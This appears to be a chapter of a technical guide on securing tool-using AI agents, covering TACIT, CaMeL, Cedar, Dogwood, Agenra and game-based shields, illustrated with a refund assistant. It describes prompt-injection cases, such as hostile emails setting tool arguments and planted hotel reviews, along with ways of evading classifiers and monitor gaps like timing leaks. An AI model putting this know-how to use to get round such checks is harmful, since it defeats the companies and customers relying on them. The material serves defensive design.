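Compilation errors caused little delay. In the customer-service tests, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and domain, and those programs usually compiled after one or two retries. One common mistake, which would often affect a refund assistant, is writing a single dollar sign before an amount. In Scala text that contains variables, a dollar sign marks a variable, so the agent has to write `$$50` to produce "$50".

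### What a program can still do after it compiles

TACIT can let an agent start other programs from an approved list, but the compiler can't check what those programs do, including any tests the agent has edited. Odersky and colleagues recommend approving only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. A sandbox alone wouldn't prevent the leaks that `Classified` prevents, because it may let the agent both read a private file and contact its model provider.

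Information can also escape through timing. The function passed to `map` can't print a secret, but it could run for one second if the secret starts with A and for ten seconds if it doesn't.

The compiler doesn't check whether the program does the right thing, either. In the airline tests, the agent's library includes a function that cancels a reservation given its number. A program that cancels the wrong reservation has the same types as a correct one. The compiler also doesn't add up the money a program pays out, and Odersky and colleagues leave to future work any limits on how often a program may use a capability. A builder who used TACIT for refunds would still need a shield to check the amount of every payment.

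Someone also has to decide which data to classify. VirtusLab warns against classifying too much, since agents are useful largely because they can read and understand emails, files and web pages. For the refund assistant, the builder could classify bank details, which the model doesn't need to read. Classifying the complaint would protect the assistant from injected instructions, but another model would then have to judge whether the customer deserves a refund.

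### Static tracking compared with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also has the agent write a program, but it tracks data while the program runs. As Odersky and colleagues describe it, one model plans the work and a separate model extracts information from untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the plan and labels data as it passes through, so it can check where a value came from before a tool uses it.

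Odersky and colleagues see several advantages in checking the code before it runs. Only their types can require a piece of code to have no side effects. CaMeL's agents must write in a subset of Python that doesn't let them define functions, while TACIT's agents can use functions and recursion freely. CaMeL's labels also disappear once a value enters a model's context as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this for classified data by keeping its contents out of the context.

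This is the account of a competing system's developers, and running the check later has benefits too. A runtime monitor has the actual recipient and amount of a payment, whereas a type has to cover every value the program might produce. CaMeL also did better in many of the comparisons that Odersky and colleagues report. They ran TACIT on the four domains of AgentDojo and took CaMeL's results from its own paper. The percentages are the share of user tasks completed:

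| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four domains, trailing it by 29 percentage points in Workspace. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable in usefulness, which is generous to TACIT. Part of the difference is probably because TACIT's functions for reading emails and files in these tests return `Classified` text, so the agent has to work on material it can't read.

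The benchmark ran 963 attack trials with each model. One attack succeeded against each of CaMeL and TACIT with o4-mini-high, and none succeeded with Gemini. In the attack that succeeded against TACIT, the user had asked for hotel A, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in the hotel reviews. The agent booked hotel A correctly but quoted the reviews to the user. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the answer mentioned hotel B, although TACIT's policy allowed the agent to show public reviews.

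A builder can combine the two methods. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding runtime policies to the functions in TACIT's library, so that the compiler controls where private data can go and each action must pass a separate check. The refund assistant's program could then process bank details without revealing them to the model, while the shield enforces the daily limit.

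## Writing authorization rules that can be analysed before use

A separate check on each action needs rules, which a company could write as ordinary code inside each tool. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a to-do list application to illustrate the problems with this approach. The application's code uses four nested negative conditions to show a list only to administrators, the list's owner, and people in its reader or editor groups. A programmer could easily leave out a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly. An auditor has to read the code to find out who can see a list, and adding a new kind of user may mean changing the code in several places.

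The alternative is to write the rules in a policy language, a restricted language for stating which requests to allow. The application then sends each request to a separate engine, which applies the rules and returns a decision. If the language is restricted enough, software can also analyse the rules before anyone uses them, for example to check whether any request could get a refund without an identity check. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), was designed to allow this kind of analysis.

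### How a gateway decides a tool call

A gateway is a program that receives an agent's tool calls, checks them, and forwards those it allows. It turns each call into a request with four parts:

| Part | For a refund | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The refund assistant, acting for one customer | The login session |
| Action | `refund` | The tool the model calls |
| Resource | Order 4417 | The broker, which looks up the model's handle |
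| Context | The amount; whether the customer is still unverified; the order's age in days | The amount from the model, the rest from company systems |

The rules can limit the refund amount regardless of what the model writes, but the "unverified" flag has to come from the identity service. If the flag were an argument of the refund tool, a hostile email could get the model to set it to false. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction in a discount rule, which takes the order quantity from the model's call but the customer's tier from a login token that the model can't alter.

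Two Cedar rules for refunds could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when   { context.amount <= 200 }
unless { context.unverified };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when   { resource.underInvestigation };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. It therefore refuses any request that no rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Rules can't change data, so the same request with the same data always gets the same decision.

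*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, for example by reading an attribute that doesn't exist. Ignoring a `permit` rule is cautious, but if someone misspells `underInvestigation` in the `forbid` rule, Cedar skips the prohibition and the `permit` rule lets the refund through.

Cedar's validator catches such mistakes before the rules go into use. It compares the rules with a schema that lists the kinds of principal and resource, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. It also requires a rule to check that an optional attribute is present before reading it. Cutler and colleagues proved that a rule that passes validation can't cause a type error if the data fits the schema and everything the rule refers to exists. Validation is optional, so the builder should set up the deployment process to reject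 any rule that hasn't passed.

### Turning rules into formulas

Validation can't determine which requests a set of rules allows. To work that out, Cedar translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, the kind of program that Agent-C uses to check tool calls. The solver searches for values that make a formula true, and the formula can involve numbers, strings and sets.

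Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that this translation is decidable, sound and complete. Decidable means that an algorithm exists that always reaches an answer. Sound means that if the analysis finds no request that breaks a stated limit, no such request exists. Complete means that any request it finds could really occur.

Groups made completeness difficult. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but membership can't be circular. Without this constraint, a solver might report a violation in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. A formula stating that no team belongs to itself would rule this out, but if it covers all teams, the problem becomes undecidable and the solver may run out of time. Cutler and colleagues therefore state the condition only for the finite set of teams and other entities that the rules under analysis mention, and they prove that this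 is enough for completeness.

To keep its rules analysable, Cedar is quite limited in what it can express. It has no general loops or memory of earlier requests, and it can match text only with simple wildcards. Rules can search only sets and the hierarchy of groups, and can multiply a number only by a constant. For example, a rule can't calculate a refund limit by multiplying an item's price by the number returned, because neither value is a constant. The application has to calculate that limit and supply it in the context.

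Rego, the language of the open-source project Open Policy Agent, by contrast builds on Datalog, a language for logical queries, and lets policy writers define their own hierarchies and ways of combining rules. But whether two Datalog programs are equivalent is undecidable, so no tool could offer Cedar's comparison for every Rego policy. OpenFGA follows Google's Zanzibar system, which grants access through relationships such as "owner of this folder". According to Cutler and colleagues, Zanzibar doesn't support rules based on attributes, so it is a poor fit for limits on amounts.

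In a 2024 paper's tests on three sample applications, Cedar made decisions 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. Most of the paper's authors worked at AWS, and they tested OpenFGA with an in-memory store that its developers had told them was mainly for debugging and wasn't optimised. The speed difference hardly matters for agents, so analysis is the better reason to choose Cedar. Even Rego's median decision time on the largest version of one application was under 0.7 milliseconds, far less than a language model needs to write a call.

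Progent, a 2025 system for controlling agents' privileges, also combines a small rule language with an SMT solver. Ray groups it with other agent guardrails that each use a fixed language and checker and report measured violation rates. Cedar's guarantee depends on excluding from the language anything the solver can't decide, so using a solver isn't enough on its own to provide it.

### Comparing an old refund rule with a new one

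Suppose the company decides to refuse refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A developer adds the new condition to the exception in the `permit` rule:

```
unless { context.unverified && context.orderAge > 90 };
```

The rule now looks stricter because it has one more condition. To check this, let *a* be the amount, let *u* be true if the customer is unverified, and let *d* be the order's age in days. Leaving aside the `forbid` rule, which hasn't changed, the two versions allow a refund when:

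- Old: *a* ≤ 200 and not *u*
- New: *a* ≤ 200 and not (*u* and *d* > 90)

The analysis first uses the solver to find a request that the new rule allows and the old rule refuses. Since the new rule requires *a* ≤ 200, the old rule can refuse the request only if *u* is true. The new rule then allows it only if *d* ≤ 90. The solver might therefore return a request to refund $100 to an unverified customer for a ten-day-old order.

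It then searches for a request that the old rule allows and the new one refuses. The old rule allows a request only if *u* is false, and the new rule would refuse that request only if *u* were true, so no such request exists. The new rule therefore allows everything the old rule did, and it also allows payments to unverified customers if their orders are recent.

The developer should have written `||` ("or") instead of `&&` ("and"). With that correction, the first question has no solution. The second question returns a request such as a $100 refund to a verified customer for a 120-day-old order, which the company wanted to refuse. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the mistake. A test with an unverified customer and a 120-day-old order would have passed, because the faulty rule refuses that refund too.

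In 2024, Cutler and colleagues rewrote the rules of their three sample applications and measured how long it took to check whether the new rules still allowed exactly the same requests. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to run the check on every edit.

The same method can find a rule that never allows anything, such as AWS's example of a refund rule that requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. It can also find a rule that always allows an action, or a prohibition that completely cancels a permission.

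The most useful question for a safety assessor is whether the rules ever allow anything beyond a fixed limit. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) write such limits as short Cedar policies called ceilings, and check that the full policy allows nothing outside them. A ceiling for refunds could limit each refund to $200 and forbid refunds to unverified customers. They also use floors, which describe requests that the policy must allow, because a policy that refused every refund would satisfy the ceiling.

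These answers depend on Cedar's translation and on the engine that makes the decisions. Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct on paper, and were still working on a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs. Nobody has proved the engine's Rust code correct, but Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a much shorter model of it in Lean and proved properties of the model, such as default refusal. They then ran millions of random inputs through both programs to check that the outputs matched. They found four bugs while writing proofs and 21 through testing. This is good evidence, but the Rust engine remains part of the trusted base.

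### AgentCore Policy and content classifiers

Amazon released AgentCore Policy, a product for agents built around Cedar, as a preview in December 2025 and for general use in March 2026. It checks calls at a gateway between agents and the tools they reach through the Model Context Protocol. Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway refuses every call that no rule permits.

AgentCore generates the Cedar schema from the tools' descriptions. A company can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English. If it describes them in English, a language model drafts the Cedar rules, and Cedar's validator and analysis check them for errors. When someone attaches a set of rules to a gateway, the analysis runs again on the whole set, and AgentCore rejects the set if the analysis finds a logical error such as a conflict. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves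 out any that the rules would always refuse.

AWS writes that feedback from Cedar makes the drafted rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. Its post shows that a company can buy this kind of gateway, but doesn't measure how many harmful calls the gateway stops or how many useful ones it blocks.

In June 2026 Amazon let rules use scores from Guardrails, its content classifiers, which might estimate how likely a piece of text is to be a prompt attack. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes these scores and also lists deterministic enforcement as a benefit. When a rule uses a score, only the step from score to decision is deterministic. The score is an estimate that can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to lower it by rewording an email. Analysing the rule can't establish that hostile text will receive a high score.

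The harm a wrong score can do depends on the type of rule that uses it. In a `forbid` rule, a score can only take permissions away, so if the classifier misses an attack, the $200 limit and the identity check still apply. A `permit` rule that allowed unverified customers a refund whenever the attack score was low would be much riskier, because a single missed attack could lead to a refund that no other rule would have allowed. A builder can find such rules by treating the score as an input that can take any value and checking whether the policy stays within its ceiling.

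### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The refund rule limits each refund to $200, but it doesn't enforce the company's daily limit. If the assistant issues two refunds of $150 to the same customer, each passes the check, and the customer receives $300. Cedar can't detect this because it evaluates each request separately.

A builder who runs Cedar directly can supply the day's total as part of the context:

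```
when { context.refundedToday + context.amount <= 200 }
```

The first refund passes because 0 + 150 is at most 200, and the second fails because 150 + 150 is 300. Cedar's analysis still works, since it treats the total as a number that could have any value. But the analysis doesn't cover the code that keeps the total, so the builder must check that this code adds each refund on approval.

In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. The policy engine records each call and its outcome, and rules can refer to that history. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Other rules can count earlier calls or add up their amounts. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

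A rule that adds up amounts has to count the right events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because no transfer has finished and there are no responses yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so it refuses the third transfer.

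Dogwood's history covers only one session, so each new session starts a new count. If each conversation with the refund assistant is a session, a customer can receive $200 in one conversation and another $200 in the next. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so the company's code could derive it from the customer number to make all of a customer's conversations share a history. The model must have no way to change the identifier.

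Even then, Dogwood would be an unreliable way to enforce the daily limit in AgentCore:

- Adding or updating a history rule ends all active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. A rule change at noon would therefore erase the morning's refunds from the count.
- The billing system's automatic $50 refund doesn't pass through the gateway, so it isn't in the history.
- A rule can look back over the past 24 hours at most. Windows that follow the calendar, such as "today", are still on Dogwood's roadmap, according to InfoQ.

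The company should therefore keep the running total in the billing system's records and use Dogwood for rules about a single session, such as requiring approval before a payment.

Dogwood is also at an early stage. AgentCore supports it as a hosted service, but AWS intends the open-source interpreter for exploring and testing the language. It advises against using the interpreter for authorization in production. A company that builds its own version needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage for the history. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's history rules. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

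### Agenra's verified quotas

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that some analysis is possible even when whether a call is allowed depends on earlier calls. Each permission in its language specifies an action, a resource and a quota, which limits how many times the agent may use the permission. The program that checks calls is compiled from Lean, and many of the proofs are about the functions that actually run, whereas Cedar's proofs are about a model of its engine.

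Agenra deducts a call from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so a payment that times out still counts. Quotas count calls, not amounts, and don't reset daily. To enforce a $150 limit within one task, a builder could offer a tool that pays exactly $50 per call and give it a quota of three.

Quotas make rule changes harder to judge, because a more generous rule can stop useful work. Suppose Agenra has two permissions, which it searches in order:

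1. One refund on order B.
2. One refund on order A.

The assistant can refund order A and then order B. The company now widens the first permission to cover either A or B. When the assistant refunds A, Agenra uses that permission because it is the first one that matches. The remaining permission covers only A, so the assistant can refund A a second time but can't refund B.

A better way of choosing which permission to use would not always help. Suppose one permission allows a refund for A or B, another allows a refund for A or C, and each works once. If the assistant refunds A first, the checker must use up one of the permissions before the next refund is requested. It can then no longer allow a refund for B if it used the first permission, or for C if it used the second.

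Agenra therefore checks whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. It looks for a way to match each use of an old permission with a use of a new one, so that the new quotas never run out first. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 rule changes. The checker approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote the changes themselves, mostly as variations on a policy with four permissions, so the results don't show how often the checker would succeed on changes that companies make.

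A rule change can preserve all the useful work an agent could already do and still be unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may email a report once. Raising that quota to two preserves every sequence of actions that was allowed before, so the checker approves the change, but the agent can now send a second email. A builder therefore needs a separate check for forbidden outcomes. Agenra provides one by searching every sequence up to a chosen length, using a list of possible tool results that the builder supplies.

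All these guarantees assume that Agenra handles one call at a time and that the tools do only what their descriptions declare. They also depend on the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the Lean program being correct.

### Which history rules software can analyse

Ray proves a limit on analysing whether a set of rules can ever fire, meaning whether any sequence of calls would violate them. A developer would want to know this about any new rule, since one that can never fire is probably a mistake.

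Whether rules can ever fire is undecidable if they can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write rules that follow a program step by step and fire only if it stops. A method that always determined whether rules can fire would also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. A gate can still enforce such rules while the agent runs, because it only has to update the counters after each call.

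Ray also describes a large class of rules for which the question is decidable. In this class:

- counters only go up;
- each test compares one counter, plus the amount in the current call if needed, with a fixed number;
- a rule about individual customers uses only the counters of the customer in the current call.

For these rules, the question is in PSPACE, which means a computer can answer it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules. The time needed may still grow exponentially.

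The refund assistant's daily limit shows why the problem becomes manageable. Once a customer's total exceeds $200, the exact amount doesn't matter, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as one case. It also needs to follow only one customer, because the rule applies to each customer separately and in the same way. The class also includes rules that require an identity check before a refund or forbid any message after a user revokes permission.

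Small changes can take a rule outside this class. If a reversed refund lowers the customer's total, the counter no longer only goes up. A rule that compares a customer's refunds with their purchases has to compare two counters, which Ray notes can make the question undecidable again. Dogwood's totals over the past 24 hours also fall as old refunds drop out, so Ray's result doesn't cover them. It does cover totals for each calendar day, provided that a trusted clock supplies the date. A calendar-day limit is therefore a better choice than a rolling one for a builder who expects to analyse the rules.

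### What a proof about rules leaves out

A proof about the rules shows which requests the engine allows, but not what the tools do with them. It can therefore be correct even if the catalog is wrong or the agent can bypass the gateway. For example, AgentCore's schema comes from the tools' descriptions, which may omit effects.

The rules may also fail to express what the company meant. If someone types 2,000 instead of 200, the rule still passes validation, can be satisfied, and doesn't allow every refund. Comparing it with the previous version would reveal the change. A new rule has no previous version, so the company would find the mistake only by checking the rule against a ceiling that contains the right number or by reading the rule carefully.

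Vatsa and colleagues measured how often language models make such mistakes when they write Cedar policies from English requirements. A model working alone wrote a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 66.0% of 200 cases. AutoCedar raised this to 89.0% by having a reviewer approve the meaning of each requirement, then using Cedar's tools to check the model's policy against the approved version.

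Some mistakes are in the schema itself. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of an app in which band members may download the tracks of their own album. If the schema records only each user's role, such as "band member", a rule based on that role lets members of any band download the album. Similarly, a refund schema that recorded only whether someone was a customer, and not which orders were theirs, would let any customer claim a refund on anyone's order. Later checks can't find this error because they all use the same schema, so a person has to notice it when reviewing the schema.

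## Computing the shield from the tool model

Authorization rules can't block the billing system's automatic refund, because it never passes through the gateway. The shield therefore has to block any action that leads to a state from which that refund could break the daily limit. Software can find those states in advance from the catalog and the rules.

### The safety game

The method treats the agent and its environment as opponents in a game with a finite number of states. In each round the environment moves, then the agent acts, and the two choices together determine the next state. In the safety games that Bloem and colleagues use, the agent's side wins if play never leaves a given set of safe states. A shield that can beat an opponent trying to break the refund limit will also work with a billing system that pays refunds for other reasons.

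Alshiekh and colleagues build each game state by pairing a state of the rules with a state of the environment model. The refund rules depend on two facts, and the catalog adds a third:

- whether the assistant has checked the customer's identity (2 possibilities);
- how much the customer has received today, from $0 to $200 in steps of $50 (5 possibilities);
- whether the automatic $50 refund is still possible (2 possibilities).

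This gives 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 safe states. Any total above $200 leads to a separate error state, as does a refund the assistant issues without an identity check. In each round, the billing system can pay the automatic refund, if that is still possible, or do nothing. The assistant can check identity, refund one of four amounts, send an email or do nothing. A refused call counts as doing nothing.

### Removing the lost states

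Let *F* be the set of safe states, and let δ(*s*, *e*, *a*) be the state that follows *s* when the environment makes move *e* and the agent then takes action *a*. The algorithm starts with *W*₀ = *F* and repeats this step:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = { *s* in *W*ᵢ : for every possible *e* there is an *a* such that δ(*s*, *e*, *a*) is in *W*ᵢ }

Each round removes every state where the environment has a move that no reply can counter. The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, *W*, which contains every state from which the agent's side can keep the rule forever.

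In the first round of the refund game, the algorithm removes the two states where the total is $200 and the automatic refund is still possible, one with identity checked and one without. From either state the billing system can bring the total to $250, and no reply by the assistant can lower it. In the second round the algorithm finds no states from which the billing system could force play into those two, because only a refund by the assistant leads there, and the shield can block it. The winning region therefore has 18 states.

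The shield permits an action only if the next state is in *W*. Suppose the assistant has checked identity, the customer has received $100, and the automatic refund is still possible. A one-step check would allow another $100, since the total would be exactly $200. The shield blocks it because it leads to a lost state. It permits $50, which leaves room for the automatic refund. For a customer with a confirmed identity, the largest refund the shield permits is:

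| Received today | Automatic refund still possible | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $150 | $200 |
| $50 | $100 | $150 |
| $100 | $50 | $100 |
| $150 | None | $50 |
| $200 | Lost state | None |

If the automatic refund stops being possible only when the billing system pays it, the table reduces to the rule that the assistant itself may refund at most $150 per customer per day. A person could work this out without solving a game and use it to check the software's answer. The third fact becomes useful if the billing system can also report that no automatic refund will come today, because the shield can then let the assistant refund the last $50.

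The removals can also spread backwards over several rounds, which makes them harder to work out by hand. This happens in the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, where the valve must stay open for three seconds and the tank can gain 2 litres in each. With levels counted in whole litres, a tank at 98 litres is lost if the valve must stay open for one more second. A tank at 96 litres is therefore lost with two seconds to go, and a tank at 94 litres with three. The full game, which also requires that the tank never run dry, has 602 states.

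Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions between them, according to *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020). Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 30 such facts produce about a billion. The refund rules avoid this growth because they treat customers separately. The same 20-state game works for every customer, and the shield only has to store each customer's current state. A daily budget for the whole company would link the customers, and the game would have to track the shared total as well.

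### Refusing an action or replacing it

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then break the rule whatever the agent did next. No shield could block less and still guarantee the rule in every such environment. But this second result depends on the model. If the automatic refund never arrives, the $100 refund that the shield blocked would have been harmless.

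They also describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this with a yes-or-no mask over the actions at every step. A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Bloem and colleagues had to replace unsafe outputs because a hardware circuit must produce an output at every step.

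Replacing a language-model agent's calls is often a bad idea. If the shield turned a $100 refund into a $50 one, the customer would receive the wrong amount and the agent might email them about a $100 refund. The agent can pause, so the shield should instead refuse the call and return the permitted amounts. Alshiekh and colleagues offer another option, in which the agent ranks several actions, such as "refund $100, otherwise hand the case to a colleague", and the shield takes the first safe one.

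Some agent guards look ahead without solving a game. *SafeMCP* (2026) also counts a state as unsafe if every available action leads to catastrophic failure, but it uses a language model to find such states. This may work where nobody has written a model of the environment, though it doesn't provide the same guarantee because the language model can miss unsafe states.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

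Ray asks which rules any program of this kind could enforce. In his model, actions can't be undone, and a gate must decide on each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate must be sound, meaning it never lets the sequence of executed actions break the rule, and transparent, meaning it never blocks or changes anything in a sequence that complies with the rule. Without transparency, a gate could enforce every safety property by refusing every action.

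Assuming that at least one sequence complies with the rule, Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's checker can recognise which histories are still permitted. These conditions are sufficient because the gate can run the checker on the history plus the proposed action, and refuse the action if the result is no longer a permitted history.

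For the other direction, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless sequence whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some permitted sequence. The gate has to allow each action in the forbidden sequence, because at that point the agent may still be following a permitted one. The gate therefore lets the entire forbidden sequence through.

Ray's rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation fails in this way. A gate can't undo a payment it has allowed if no confirmation comes, but blocking the payment may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Choosing at random or substituting another action doesn't help.

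A program that could buffer the payment would solve this problem. It would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, then release both. If no confirmation came, no money would move. This works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation doesn't depend on the money having arrived. The same conditions matter for staging.

A builder can often replace such a rule with a similar safety property. For example, a gate can enforce "no new payment until the last one has been confirmed" by refusing the next payment. At most one payment can then stay unconfirmed forever. A deadline such as "confirm within an hour" is also a safety property, but a gate that can only refuse actions can't enforce it, because refusing actions doesn't prevent the hour from passing.

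Ray points out that a checker with only a fixed number of slots for storing values can't count, so it couldn't keep a running total for every customer. His checkers therefore add a counter for each customer, or for each customer and day. The theorem also assumes that the checker receives correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information. Judges that sometimes answer these questions wrongly need a different analysis, based on error rates.

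Ray's model includes only the agent's own actions, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a total that the billing system can raise. Solving the game for the refund assistant produces a rule that the theorem does cover, because it limits only the assistant's own actions, to at most $150 a day. A gate can enforce this rule with one counter per customer and day.

### Agents that get stuck

Even a shield that blocks as little as possible can leave an agent unable to finish its task. Suppose a customer who has already received $100 is owed another $100, and the automatic refund is still possible. The shield's proof guarantees that the assistant has some permitted action, but that may only be sending an email or doing nothing. If the assistant is refused without an explanation, it may request the same refund repeatedly.

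*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this with several existing guards. In one task, a user asks for a business-class flight that company rules don't allow. AgentSpec, which enforces written rules, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't tell the agent to book economy, and five runs ended without any booking. In another task, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. The judge wrongly treated each call as needing the user's confirmation, and the agent had no way to satisfy the judge.

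MENTOR is a shield for agents that follow a written manual. It tries to prevent such dead ends by also giving the agent its next step. One example manual, for business travel, requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. Language-model agents translate the manual into two kinds of formal rule. Rules about the order of tool calls use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no booking until a distance check" and "eventually a successful booking". Rules about tool arguments, such as the travel class, go to an SMT solver.

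Software then turns the ordering rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. In each state it marks the calls that would break a rule, immediately or unavoidably later, and the calls that bring the task closer to completion. For a trip from Toronto to Chicago, the shield works like this:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.
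2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so flying is allowed.
3. The agent tries to book business class. The user gave no urgent reason, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.
4. The agent books economy and ends the task.

If the agent had tried to end the task before booking, MENTOR would have blocked that too. This turns "eventually book the trip" into "don't finish while a booking is outstanding", which a gate can enforce. But blocking the end of the task can't make the agent do the work, so MENTOR eventually stops blocking it, after 25 tool calls on one benchmark.

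Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs completed it within the rules. These are some of the results when MENTOR returned its advice as text:

| Domain and model | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% |
| Bank, Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% |
| Operations, GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |

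Each domain has only about 40 to 60 tasks, so the three-point gain in the last row could easily be chance. The larger gains are convincing evidence that advice helps, especially for weak models. MENTOR wasn't always the best guard for a single run. With Qwen3.6 in the Operations domain, agents succeeded 84% of the time under AgentSpec and 79% under MENTOR. Those AgentSpec rules came from MENTOR's translation process.

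For open models, MENTOR can also mask the tokens of unsafe calls and raise the probability of useful ones. This helped Llama 3.1 on the tasks where it repeatedly failed to follow written advice. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are each acceptable can be unsafe together.

MENTOR's guarantee is weaker than the refund shield's because it depends on language models being correct. One model writes the formal rules, and MENTOR tests them against example runs but can't prove that they match the manual. When Claude Sonnet wrote the rules instead of Claude Opus 5, the share of Operations tasks that Qwen3 completed in all three runs fell from 64% to 34%. A second model, the labeler, converts the user's request and any free-text tool results into facts for the shield. In one domain, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemma 4 as the labeler reduced the same measure from 80% to 7%.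 Hostile text in a tool result could also mislead the labeler, and the shield would then apply its rules to the wrong state. Typed tool results reduce this risk because ordinary code can read them.

### Computing a shield from logs

The refund game requires a list of everything the environment can do, but it doesn't use probabilities. An opponent could therefore make a tool that occasionally malfunctions do so every time, and the shield might have to forbid the tool. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) instead limits the probability of harm during a task and estimates that probability from logs of earlier runs.

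An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that describe the state, such as whether the agent has write permission, then lists the types of tool call and the possible next states for each. One extra action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task. The engineer uses the logs to count how often each call led to each next state.

These frequencies are only estimates, so Baheri and Wei also consider the nearby probabilities that are consistent with the data. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes and the logs contain 1,000 uses, all harmless. If that call is considered on its own, their formula still allows a 4.3% chance of harm at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 0.43% takes 100 times as much data. If the logs contain too few uses of a call, the method assumes any listed outcome could have any probability.

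Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest possible risk of harm within *k* more steps from state *s*. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. In any other state, *V*₀(*s*) is 0, and the later values are:

*V*ₖ(*s*) = the maximum, over permitted actions *a* and probabilities *q* that the data allow for *a* in *s*, of Σ *q*(*s′*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, the result holds for any agent that obeys the shield, including a hostile one. A company can therefore replace the language model without recomputing the shield, as in the refund game.

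A shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, so it always passes this test. Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". To find a better one, their algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids actions one at a time until the risk is within the budget. It favours removals that reduce risk without disrupting the normal task, and it tries to keep the goal reachable.

They describe this as seeking the least restrictive shield but don't claim the algorithm always finds it. With a risk budget, there may be no single least restrictive shield. Suppose the budget is 5% and an agent could take two actions in succession, each with a 3% chance of harm. Together they carry a risk of 5.9%, so the shield can permit either one but not both. The refund game has no such conflict, since the shield can permit all the actions that keep play in the winning region.

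Baheri and Wei tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built shields from 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was always within the calculated limit. The limits were conservative. With 12,000 logged episodes, they averaged 7.4%, while the true worst-case risk averaged 0.8%.

Baheri and Wei also built a simulated file system in which an agent has to make an authorised change to production files. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, forbade nothing, and let a hostile controller cause harm every time. A shield that forbade every rarely seen action was safe but blocked 80.2% of the available choices. Baheri and Wei's shield was also safe and blocked 4.2%.

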